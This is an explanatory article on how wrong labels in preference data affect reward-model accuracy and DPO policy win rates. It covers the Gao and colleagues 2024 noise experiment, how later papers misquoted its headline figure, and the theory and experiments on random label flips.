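# How modest noise in preference labels affects policy win rates

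## How preference labels train a policy, and how damage from wrong labels is measured

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. An annotator, either a person or another model, reads a prompt with two responses and marks one as better. The prompt, responses and label form a preference pair, and a public dataset may hold a hundred thousand pairs or more. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists this stage alongside supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert calls preference training more complex than supervised fine-tuning, partly because of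 noisy data.

Some preference labels are wrong. Researchers measure the harm mainly by how often a model trained to score responses gives the better one a higher score, and by how often the finished policy's responses beat a rival policy's (the win rate). The two measures do not always change together. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reported that a 10-percentage-point increase in wrong labels could lower the win rate by 30 percentage points, but only where more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. In other experiments, both measures fell slightly.

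### From one label to a trained policy

Take a forum post and two summaries of it, A and B. An annotator marks A as better. Most training methods treat that choice as a draw from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score, the reward r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores matters:

p(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

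If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the annotator picks A about 73% of the time. The other 27% of labels favour the worse summary, so under this model even careful annotators will sometimes disagree.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the label in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a score, by minimizing this loss over the preference pairs:

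L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the labelled winner, y_l is the loser, and the difference in brackets is the reward margin. Training on the pair above widens A's lead over B. If the annotator had marked B by mistake, the same loss would push the other way, and more strongly if the reward model already favoured A. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(margin), so when the model already scores A higher by 1, the gradient has size 0.27 with the right label and 0.73 with the wrong one.

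In the second step the policy π learns to produce responses with high scores while staying close to a reference policy π_ref. The reference is usually the SFT model, the supervised fine-tuned model from which preference training starts. The objective is to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The constant β is the price of moving. At a high price the policy stays near its starting point even where more reward is available; at a low price, small differences in reward carry it a long way. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for charging a price at all: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

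This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by the sum Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which confirms that π* is the best policy. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*.

The exponential makes the optimal policy very sensitive to β. Suppose the SFT model gives A and B equal probability and the reward model scores A 1 higher than B. With β = 1, the optimal policy makes A 2.7 times as likely as B. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. If the reward model wrongly scores B higher by 1, the same ratios favour B. Real training only approaches this optimum, usually through a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

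Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

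The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. In DPO, each label acts directly on the policy by raising the probability of the labelled winner relative to the loser, even if the label is wrong.

A reward model can also improve responses without further training of the policy. In best-of-n, the SFT model draws n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This takes a lot of compute, since every query requires n responses, but it tests the reward model without the complications of reinforcement learning. If no two responses tie, the response a perfect scorer picks from 20 draws would beat another independent draw 20 times in 21, or about 95% of the time. A response picked by a scorer with random outputs would win half the time.

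### Injected and natural noise

In a flip experiment, the experimenter reverses the labels on a chosen share of the preference pairs, called the flip rate η, trains as usual, and compares the result with a run on the unflipped data. These reversals are called injected noise, and they add to the wrong labels already in the data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, ran the experiment on HH, a set of dialogues from Anthropic, and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. They reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels and trained both reward models and DPO policies. Each reward model picked the best of 20 responses, each policy generated its own response, and GPT-5 compared these responses with the SFT model's.

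The 0% run in this design still contains natural noise, the wrong labels that came with the dataset, as Wang and colleagues warn. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling new responses and labelling them with a gold reward model, a large scoring model whose preferences are treated as correct. Their 0% run has no label errors by that model's standard.

Natural noise also reduces the number of wrong labels that injected flips add, because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. If a share ν of the labels is wrong at the start and the experimenter reverses a share η at random, the share of wrong labels afterwards is ν + η − 2νη. In a dataset with 25% natural noise, flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40% produce 25%, 35% and 45% wrong labels.

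Published estimates of natural noise in preference labels range from about 1% to nearly 50%, but they don't all count the same thing. The range that papers repeat most often, 20–40%, appears in Gao and colleagues. They collected figures from earlier work and counted a label as noise if it disagreed with a ground truth, such as an expert's preference.

Other figures come from agreement between annotators. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the annotators who labelled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time, excluding comparisons on which someone was indifferent. If every pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently at the same rate e, they agree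 with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 73% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 16% for each annotator, rather than 27%. The researchers' agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest comparisons and rose to about 95% on those they had discussed. That rise suggests many disagreements were oversights, although discussion can also produce conformity.

A third approach uses a model to find wrong labels. *RLTHF* (2025), a study of how to target human annotation, trained a reward model on all the human labels, and the model's predictions contradicted 25% of those labels in HH and 20% in TL;DR. Reversing the contradicted labels raised the DPO policy's win rate against the SFT model from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. The reversals probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. However, they also made the data more consistent with a single model, which could help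 training by itself, so the gain does not show that a quarter of the HH labels were wrong.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a library that flags implausible labels, and estimated that 39% of the labels in HH are wrong. But they counted single prompt-response samples instead of pairs, and their 321,600 samples are about twice the number of pairs in the HH training set. A good response that lost to a better one may look mislabelled when a classifier scores it alone, so the 39% is a poor guide to the share of reversed pairs.

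Whether every disagreement is an error is also debatable. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from faults such as inattention or unclear guidelines, but as signal worth keeping when it comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions even undisputed labels, by checking whether the same annotator scores similar prompts consistently.

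| Source | Data | Estimate | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Human labels, MT-Bench | 19–37% | Disagreement with a ground truth |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward-model labels, TL;DR | 21–27% | Disagreement with a ground truth |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Summary comparisons | 27% | Two researchers disagree |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | InstructGPT comparisons | 27% | Two annotators disagree |
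| *RLTHF* | HH; TL;DR | 25%; 20% | A reward model trained on the labels contradicts the label |
| Pan and colleagues | HH; SHP | 39%; 48% | Cleanlab flags a single response |
| Pan and colleagues | UltraFeedback; HelpSteer; PKU-SafeRLHF | 6%; 4%; 1% | Cleanlab flags a single response |
| *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* | PRISM; PluriHarms | Over half; about a third | The median annotator's scores for similar prompts differ by 15 points or more |

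### Reward accuracy and win rate

Reward accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs on which the reward model gives the labelled winner the higher score. A margin of 0.01 in the right direction counts the same as a margin of 5, even though the two have very different effects once they pass through the exponential. Researchers can compute the same figure for a DPO policy from its implicit reward. The held-out labels also contain errors, which limit how high the measured accuracy can go.

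Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to a specified opponent's. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define it as the average of p(y preferred to y0 | x) over prompts x, policy responses y, and opponent responses y0. They prove that win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probability, is the only evaluation that both respects the preferences and weights each response by how often it occurs. Reward accuracy fails the second condition because the held-out pairs may contain responses that the policy would rarely generate.

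A win rate depends on the opponent. Wang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used the SFT model, while Rafailov and colleagues used responses from the dataset, which were human-written summaries for one task and annotators' preferred replies for the other. Comparing against a policy trained on the unflipped labels measures damage most directly. Suppose a clean-trained policy beats the SFT model 80% of the time and a noise-trained policy beats it 75% of the time, a loss of 5 points. The odds of winning have fallen from 4:1 to 3:1. If odds carry over between opponents as they do in the Bradley-Terry model, the noise-trained policy would beat the clean-trained one 43% of the time, 7 points below 50%. Against a weak opponent that the clean-trained policy beats 95% of the time, the same proportional drop in odds would lower the win rate by less than 2 points.

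The measured win rate also depends on the judge. Rafailov and colleagues had three judges compare summaries from a DPO policy with summaries from a PPO policy. DPO won 47% of the time when the judge was GPT-4 with a simple prompt, 54% when the prompt also asked for concision, and 58% when the judges were people. The win rate varied by 11 points with no change in either policy, which is more than the difference many label-flipping experiments need to detect.

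How ties are counted matters less, but it can shift the baseline win rate. Gao and colleagues count a win only when the policy's response scores strictly higher, so a tie counts against the policy. Under that rule, two identical policies that tie on a tenth of prompts would each have a win rate of 45%. If each tie counted as half a win, both would have 50%.

### Two meanings of amplification

Claims that noise is amplified on its way to the policy compare the loss of win rate with either the rise in the flip rate or the loss of reward accuracy.

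Whether label noise appears to be amplified depends on whether the drop in win rate is compared with the flip rate or with the drop in reward accuracy. In a hypothetical experiment, reversing 20% of the labels in a dataset lowers reward accuracy from 72% to 68% and the policy's win rate against the SFT model from 80% to 70%. The policy loses only half a point of win rate per point of flip rate, which is not amplification, but it loses 2.5 points per point of reward accuracy lost, which is. The finding that win rate drops 30 points for a 10-point increase in noise uses the flip rate, so a small drop in reward accuracy alongside a large drop in win rate would not confirm it.

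Even the flip-rate figure depends on how many labels were already wrong. If 25% of the labels in the example were wrong before the experiment, flipping a random 20% of all labels raised the share of wrong labels by only 10 points, to 35%. In that case, win rate fell by one point for each point of actual increase in wrong labels, instead of half a point.

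## The 2024 experiment behind the claim

The claim that 10 points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points comes from a single experiment, which Gao and colleagues ran at Google and published in April 2024. Developers were already training models on preference labels they knew were unreliable. They generally believed that fewer errors would produce a better policy, but the size of the effect was unclear.

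### A dataset with known errors

Nobody knows exactly which human preference labels are wrong, so Gao and colleagues simulated the annotators. They took the idea from B-Pref, a robotics benchmark whose designers treat one reward model's judgments as correct and corrupt them in controlled ways. Some of these corruptions make little sense for text. One, for example, bases labels only on the last part of each sample, but people rarely judge a summary by its final line.

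The experiment covered two tasks, Reddit summarization (TL;DR) and dialogue (Anthropic-Helpful, a subset of HH). For each task, Gao and colleagues trained two models from Google's T5 family. They trained the gold reward model, a T5-XXL with 11 billion parameters, on the human preference pairs. They trained the SFT model, a T5-Large with 770 million parameters, on example summaries for TL;DR and on the annotators' preferred replies for Anthropic-Helpful.

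The SFT model then wrote eight responses to each prompt, and Gao and colleagues grouped them at random into four pairs. A simulated annotator labelled every pair from the gold model's scores, with a set share of the labels wrong. The researchers raised that share from 5% to 50% in steps of 5 percentage points, and ran each setting with 5 to 10 random seeds. In each run, they trained the policy on the labels with DPO at β = 0.5. They then had the policy and the SFT model answer held-out prompts, and counted how often the gold model scored the policy's answer higher.

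### Three kinds of simulated error

Random noise reverses each label with the same probability, regardless of the responses. It simulates accidental errors, such as clicking the wrong button.

Stochastic noise depends on how close the two responses are in quality. The simulated annotator prefers the better response with probability

σ((r\*(y_w) − r\*(y_l))/γ)

where r\* is the gold score and γ is a temperature. A higher temperature makes the choice more erratic. At γ = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model. Gao and colleagues list the temperature that produces each noise rate, and interpolating between their settings gives an error rate at γ = 1 of about 21% on TL;DR and 29% on Anthropic-Helpful. An annotator who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly would therefore produce about as much noise as many published estimates find in real data, without a single slip.

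Gaussian noise simulates a reward model that has learned people's preferences imperfectly. The experiment adds a random draw from a normal distribution to each gold score and labels the response with the higher noisy score as preferred. The standard deviation of the draws, δ, controls the error rate.

To compare the three types of noise at equal rates, Gao and colleagues raised γ or δ in small steps until the simulated annotator mislabelled the target share of 1,000 sampled examples. They found no significant difference in how much harm the types did, and concluded that the harm depends on the amount of noise, not its type.

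The comparison behind that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because stochastic and Gaussian noise are almost the same once their rates match. Both make errors more likely on close pairs. Stochastic noise does this through a logistic curve and Gaussian noise through a normal curve, and a suitably scaled normal curve stays within about one percentage point of a logistic one. In effect, the experiment compared errors spread evenly over the data with errors concentrated on close pairs.

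Even that contrast fades as noise rises. The listed temperatures for TL;DR imply these chances of a wrong label:

| Gap between the two gold scores | Random, 20% noise | Stochastic, 20% noise | Random, 45% noise | Stochastic, 45% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 45% | 47% |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 45% | 38% |

At 20% noise, the stochastic annotator almost never mislabels a clear-cut pair, while random noise reverses the labels on a fifth of them. At 45%, the two annotators behave much alike. The types of noise therefore differ most at the rates where noise lowers the win rate only a little, and a modest difference in harm there would have been hard to detect.

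### The curve

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues write that a 10-point increase in noise can lead to a 30-point drop in win rate. Their results section attaches a range to that figure:

| Share of wrong labels | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Falls by less than 10 points for 10 more points of noise |
| Above 40% | Falls by 20 to 30 points for 10 more points of noise |
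| At 45% | Still above 50% |
| At 50% | Below 50% |

They give no figure for the stretch between 30% and 40%.

Because the tests stop at 50% noise, the only 10-point increase above 40% is from 40% to 50%. At 50%, a label agrees with the gold model no more often than a coin flip would. The well-known 30-point drop comes from removing the last information from the labels, which is why the curve has to steepen there. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives a similar shape for ranking errors, which stay near zero until noise approaches 50% if the data are plentiful and the better responses are easy to distinguish.

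Even at 45% noise, when the labels were only slightly better than chance, DPO produced a policy that beat the SFT model on both tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that this explains why developers can train on very noisy preferences and still see a benefit.

At 50% noise, training made the model worse. DPO still updates the policy when the labels are random, so the policy moves away from the SFT model without learning to prefer better responses. The scoring rule, which counts ties against the policy, may also have contributed slightly to the drop.

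Gao and colleagues plot the win rates without tabulating them, but the ranges they state limit how much damage the lower noise rates can have done. Suppose the policy trained on coin flips won 45% of the time. Since the win rate fell 20 to 30 points over the last step, the policy trained at 40% noise would have won 65% to 75%. Even if the policy trained on clean labels won every comparison, the first 40 points of noise would have lowered the win rate by 25 to 35 points, which is less than one point per point of noise.

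### How the range dropped out

Within weeks, citations were leaving out the range. In May 2024, *ROPO* (Liang, Chen et al.) proposed a training method that tolerates wrong labels. As motivation, it stated that a 10% increase in noise may lower DPO's win rate by 30%, but gave no starting noise rate. Just before that, it noted that many studies find noise levels of 20–40%. A reader would naturally combine the two statements and conclude that another 10 points of noise in an ordinary dataset would severely reduce DPO's win rate.

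*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same two statements in the same order. It describes the loss less precisely, as tens of percentage points, and also gives no range. It says that "even" a 10-point increase can have this effect. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, repeats the figure as a 10% increase in flips and a 30% decrease in performance.

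Liang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues also omit "percentage points". Taken literally, a 10% increase on a noise rate of 20% gives 22%, and a 30% decrease from a win rate of 80% gives 56%, a loss of 24 points. Most specialists will guess the intended meaning, but a newcomer could reasonably conclude that two extra wrong labels in a hundred eliminate most of a policy's advantage.

Im and Li cite the experiment more carefully, as evidence that performance can be highly sensitive to noise and that the effect varies between datasets. They leave out the figure.

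The papers by Liang, Cao and Xu and their colleagues all propose ways to make training robust to wrong labels, and a large loss from a little noise helps make the case for them. But the mistake can be traced to the abstract by Gao and colleagues, which gives the 20–40% estimate and then, two sentences later, the 30-point drop with no range. Anyone who relied on the abstract would have made the same mistake. The papers that made it have also reached a wide audience. Liang and colleagues published a version of ROPO at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025, and Cao and colleagues presented RE-PO at ICLR, another leading conference, in 2026.

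### What the misreading does to small flip rates

The win rate can't fall by 3 points for each point of noise at every noise level, though a reader could assume it does if the figure is given without its range. At that rate, reversing 5% of the labels would lower the win rate by 15 points, and reversing 45% would lower it by 135, which is more than a win rate can lose. Gao and colleagues found that the policy at 45% noise still beat the SFT model.

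Their results imply a much smaller loss at the low end. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, and the losses grew as noise rose. The first 5 points of noise should therefore lower the win rate by at most half as much as the first 10, or less than 5 points. That could still matter to a developer choosing between two similar models, but it would not ruin a policy. Later measurements at higher flip rates also found modest losses. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), DPO's win rate on HH fell from 84.5% with no flips to 79.6% at a 40% flip rate.

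Gao and colleagues collected published noise rates for ten combinations of labeller and dataset. Only AI-generated labels on Meta's helpfulness and safety data exceed 40%, at about 41%. The other nine rates fall between 15% and 37%. These figures seem to weaken one possible defence of the citations, that real datasets are already so close to the steep part of the curve that a little more noise would push them onto it.

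Even when 40% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, reversing a random 10% of all labels raises the share of wrong ones only to 42%, because many of the reversals correct existing errors. Reaching 50% would require reversing half of all the labels at random. Reversing only correct labels would reach 50% with a tenth of the dataset, but that would take someone who knew which labels were correct and deliberately reversed them, not careless annotators.

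The curve is steep at high error rates, so if 45% of a developer's labels are wrong, cleaning them or hiring better annotators should improve the policy far more than the same reduction in errors would in a dataset that starts at 20%.

### Attempts to limit the damage

Gao and colleagues also tested whether common training techniques could protect the policy from noisy labels. They first raised β, which keeps the policy closer to the SFT model and might limit the effect of wrong labels. This generally did not help, and with random and stochastic noise on TL;DR, a higher β sometimes lowered the win rate. Raising β also limits what the policy learns from correct labels, which probably explains the result.

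They then increased dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Dropout often stops networks from memorizing individual examples, including faulty ones, but in this experiment rates above the default of 10% significantly lowered the win rate.

Filtering the data worked better. For each pair, Gao and colleagues used the function σ to convert the gap between the two gold scores into a confidence value. A tie gives 0.5, and a wide gap gives a value near 1. They dropped every pair below a threshold and didn't replace them, since collecting new preferences is expensive in practice.

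With stochastic or Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 raised the win rate at every noise rate on both tasks, even though it removed more than half of the pairs. A confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 in gold score. Under stochastic noise in the 20% setting on TL;DR, a pair with that gap has an 18% chance of a wrong label. The chance rises as the gap shrinks, reaching 50% for a tie, so the filter removes the pairs most likely to be mislabeled. A threshold of 0.99 removed so much data that the win rate fell.

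The filter did not help with random noise, because random errors are as common on clear-cut pairs as on close ones. The filtered dataset had the same share of wrong labels as the original and fewer pairs to learn from. The three types of noise may do similar harm at equal rates, but a developer who wants to remove the errors needs to know which type is present.

Liang and colleagues object that this kind of filtering depends on a separate teacher model, which requires extra computation and may rank the wrong response higher in some domains. The experiment avoided the second problem because its confidence values came from the gold model, which defines the correct labels. A developer with such a model could correct every label. The benefit would probably be smaller if an ordinary reward model supplied the confidence values.

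### A small policy and a perfect judge

T5-Large was a small model even in 2024. Liang and colleagues ran their experiments that spring on models with 7 billion parameters, about nine times as many as T5-Large. Gao and colleagues expected their findings to carry over to other Transformer models and to other training methods, including PPO, but said this remained to be tested. They used only one type of noise at a time, whereas real data may contain several.

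The choice of judge probably matters more than the size of the policy. The gold model both supplied the correct labels and judged which response won. A policy trained on clean labels therefore learned to produce what its judge rewards, including any quirks the gold model had picked up from its imperfect human training data. People would not share all of those quirks, so they would probably have preferred the clean-trained policy less often than the gold model did. The win rate would then have started lower and had less room to fall as label noise increased.

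The point where the curve is steepest is also slightly uncertain for stochastic and Gaussian noise. Gao and colleagues set those noise rates using 1,000 examples, so sampling error could put the true rate a point or two away from the target. That error hardly matters below 30% noise. Between 40% and 50%, where each added point of noise lowers the win rate by 2 or 3 points, it could change a result by several points.

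DPO trains no separate reward model, and Gao and colleagues did not report the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward at any noise rate. Their curve relates win rate to the share of wrong labels, so it cannot show whether win rate falls faster than reward accuracy when both result from training on the same noisy data.

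## The view that modest random errors should do little harm

Random errors push a model in both directions, so most of them should cancel. If an experimenter reverses 10% of the labels in a large, accurate dataset, the correct labels still outnumber the wrong ones nine to one. On this view, flips weaken the training signal but don't reverse it, and a developer can compensate with more data. Reward accuracy and win rate should both fall only slightly until the flip rate approaches 50%.

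### How flips weaken a preference

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and an experimenter then reverses each label with probability η. A final label can favour A in two ways. Either the annotator chose A and the label survived, or the annotator chose B and the experimenter reversed it. The probability of a label for A is therefore

p' = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

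p' − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

Flipping labels at rate η multiplies A's lead over an even split by 1 − 2η. At a flip rate of 10%, a 90% preference becomes 82% and a 60% preference becomes 58%. The multiplier stays positive for every flip rate below 50%, so A remains the favourite however small its lead. With unlimited labels for every pair of responses, counting votes would recover the original ranking.

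The reward margins shrink too. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns the log-odds of the labels, log(p/(1 − p)), as its margin, and flips reduce those log-odds:

| Annotators who prefer A | Margin, no flips | Margin, 10% flips | Margin, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 0.40 |

Label flips shrink large margins most because they limit how large a margin can be. Even if every annotator prefers A, flipping 10% of the labels leaves only 90% in A's favour, so the margin cannot exceed log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20.

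A policy trained on the smaller margins moves away from the SFT model in the same direction, but not as far. Suppose the SFT model gives A and B equal probability, 90% of annotators prefer A, and β = 1. The optimal policy makes A 9 times as likely as B with clean labels and 4.6 times as likely with 10% of labels flipped. For close pairs, flipping a fraction η of labels is similar to multiplying β by 1/(1 − 2η), so training at β = 0.1 with 10% flips is much like training at β = 0.125 with clean labels.

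### The cost in data

Real datasets are finite, and a smaller lead takes more labels to detect. When n annotators label a close pair, the share who choose A has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). Flipping labels at rate η multiplies the lead by 1 − 2η but barely changes this error, so detecting the lead equally reliably takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. For a 60% preference to be two standard errors above an even split, about 96 labels are needed without flips, 152 at a 10% flip rate and 2,500 at 40%.

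The factor can also be read as a loss of data, which has a known price in reward accuracy. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite an estimate from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that each doubling of its dataset raised reward accuracy by about 1.1 points. If that rate also holds for much smaller datasets, the predicted losses are:

| Flip rate | Labels needed, relative to clean data | Clean labels that 100,000 noisy ones are worth | Predicted loss of reward accuracy |
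|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 times | 81,000 | 0.3 points |
| 10% | 1.56 times | 64,000 | 0.7 points |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 36,000 | 1.6 points |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 16,000 | 2.9 points |
| 40% | 25 times | 4,000 | 5.1 points |
| 45% | 100 times | 1,000 | 7.3 points |

Raising the flip rate from 0% to 10% lowers accuracy by 0.7 points, while raising it from 40% to 45% lowers accuracy by 2.2 points. The curve starts out flat and steepens towards 50%, the same general shape that Gao and colleagues found for win rate. Lost data is enough to explain this shape.

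The accuracy lost to flipped labels varies between datasets. Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences, raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% on average, depending on the model. At those rates, a 20% flip rate would lower accuracy by roughly 4 to 7 points.

The quality of the final responses may also depend only weakly on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on the labels and recorded the highest average gold score that each could achieve through best-of-n. This peak rose very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On such a curve, reducing 300,000 labels to the number of clean labels they would be equivalent to at a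 10% flip rate would lose 6% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 labels. The loss would be 14% at a 20% flip rate and 48% at 40%.

The experiment probably understates how much losing data would hurt a developer. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have, to choose the best n for each reward model, so they could stop before further selection did harm. Aouad and colleagues also reduced the data by removing whole prompts, whereas flips weaken the evidence on every prompt.

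### What the proofs guarantee

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same cost in data for a trained policy. They alter the DPO loss so that its average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels:

L_robust = [(1 − ε)L(y_w, y_l) − εL(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the flip rate, L(y_w, y_l) is the DPO loss for the label as recorded, and L(y_l, y_w) is the loss for the opposite label. Subtracting the second term cancels the average effect of the wrong labels. Dividing by 1 − 2ε restores the strength of the signal but also magnifies random error.

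With n preference pairs and d parameters, the policy's average reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most an amount of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

This limit is 1.25 times as high when 10% of labels are flipped as when labels are clean, and 5 times as high when 40% are flipped. Lowering it to the clean level requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. This is the same factor as in the vote count.

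Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit of roughly the same order for the error in the policy's implicit reward margins. In their setting, noise therefore worsens the guarantees for the reward and the policy at the same rate, with no amplification between the two. But the proof requires a known flip rate, a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features (up to a normalizing constant), and an SFT model whose responses cover those features well. It applies to the altered loss, not to ordinary DPO. It also gives only an upper limit, and two quantities with similar limits can still fall by different amounts.

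*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* makes a more general argument based on ranking. The optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's probability for each response by exp(r/β)/Z, so a response with a higher learned reward gets a larger multiplier. If the learned reward ranks every response correctly, probability shifts from worse responses to better ones, so the average true reward must rise above the SFT model's, however small the margins have become.

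The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the gain in average true reward over the SFT model equals the covariance, across the SFT model's responses, between true reward and the ratio π/π_ref. No real reward model ranks every pair correctly, but the policy still improves if this covariance is positive. The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the improvement, though, so it covers a policy that barely beats the SFT model as well as one that wins almost every comparison.

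Random flips can also change a learned ranking, even with unlimited data, if annotators compare some pairs far more often than others. Flips shrink the measured margin between two responses, and a Bradley-Terry reward model, which gives each response one score, cannot always match the shrunken margins of all pairs at once. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true scores of 4.1, 4, 2 and 0, and annotators almost always compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. At a 10% flip rate, the margin between A and D shrinks from 4.1 to 2.06. The margins between B and C and between C and D each shrink from 2 to 1.42, which places B about 2.83 above D, so the reward model ranks B above A. Comparing all pairs equally often prevents this error, which in this example affects only responses of similar quality.

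Im and Li analyse ordinary preference training, including DPO, when it stops after a limited number of steps. They represent prompts as two clusters of points on a high-dimensional sphere, one for each of two possible answers. If the clusters are tight and far apart, ranking errors stay close to zero until the flip rate ε is within a small distance of 50%, and that distance shrinks roughly as √(log N/N) for N training pairs. With looser clusters, the data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), where γ measures how tight the clusters are. The 1/(1 − 2ε)² factor for flips is the same as before, and the 1/γ² factor reflects the extra data needed when preferences are hard to tell apart.

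Im and Li tested this by training Llama models to choose between two fixed answers to statements about an AI's behaviour. Accuracy held up at higher rates of flipped labels for a behaviour whose two clusters lay further apart in the model's internal representation. An instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters separated the clusters better than a base model with 3 billion and was more robust. However, choosing between two fixed answers is much easier than judging two long responses, and Im and Li measured ranking accuracy rather than win rate.

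### Reward models and policies trained on flipped labels

Shen and colleagues tested reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. They conclude that flips have little effect until the rate reaches 30–40%, and they attribute this to shrinking margins. As they flipped more labels, the probability that the models assigned to the better response moved towards 0.5 but generally did not cross it. On UltraFeedback, a set of preferences generated by GPT-4, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086 at 30%, apparently because the model trained on unflipped labels had been overconfident.

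Percentages of peak accuracy make the losses look smaller than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model starts at 70% accuracy, keeping 95% of that leaves it at 66.5%. Keeping 79%, as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH did, would leave it at about 55%, nearly three-quarters of the way down to guessing.

The HH results also test the argument that random flips act like a loss of data. When Shen and colleagues trained on subsets of HH, they needed only 10–25% of the data, depending on the model, to exceed 95% of full-data accuracy. A 30% flip rate should leave the equivalent of 16% of the labels, so the models should have kept close to 95% of their accuracy, but they kept only 79% to 93%. Flips therefore did more harm than the loss of data alone would explain.

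For win rates, the best evidence for this view comes from *On Symmetric Losses*. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the preferred responses from 20,000 pairs, then ran DPO for one pass over the pairs at β = 0.1. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with reference responses from the dataset on 1,024 prompts:

| Flip rate | DPO win rate, HH | DPO win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
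| 0% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

Reversing a fifth of the labels lowered the win rate by 2 to 3 points, and reversing two-fifths lowered it by about 5. Each figure is an average over 10 random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points. The seeds varied only the policy's responses, not its training, so the standard deviation does not measure how much results would differ between training runs.

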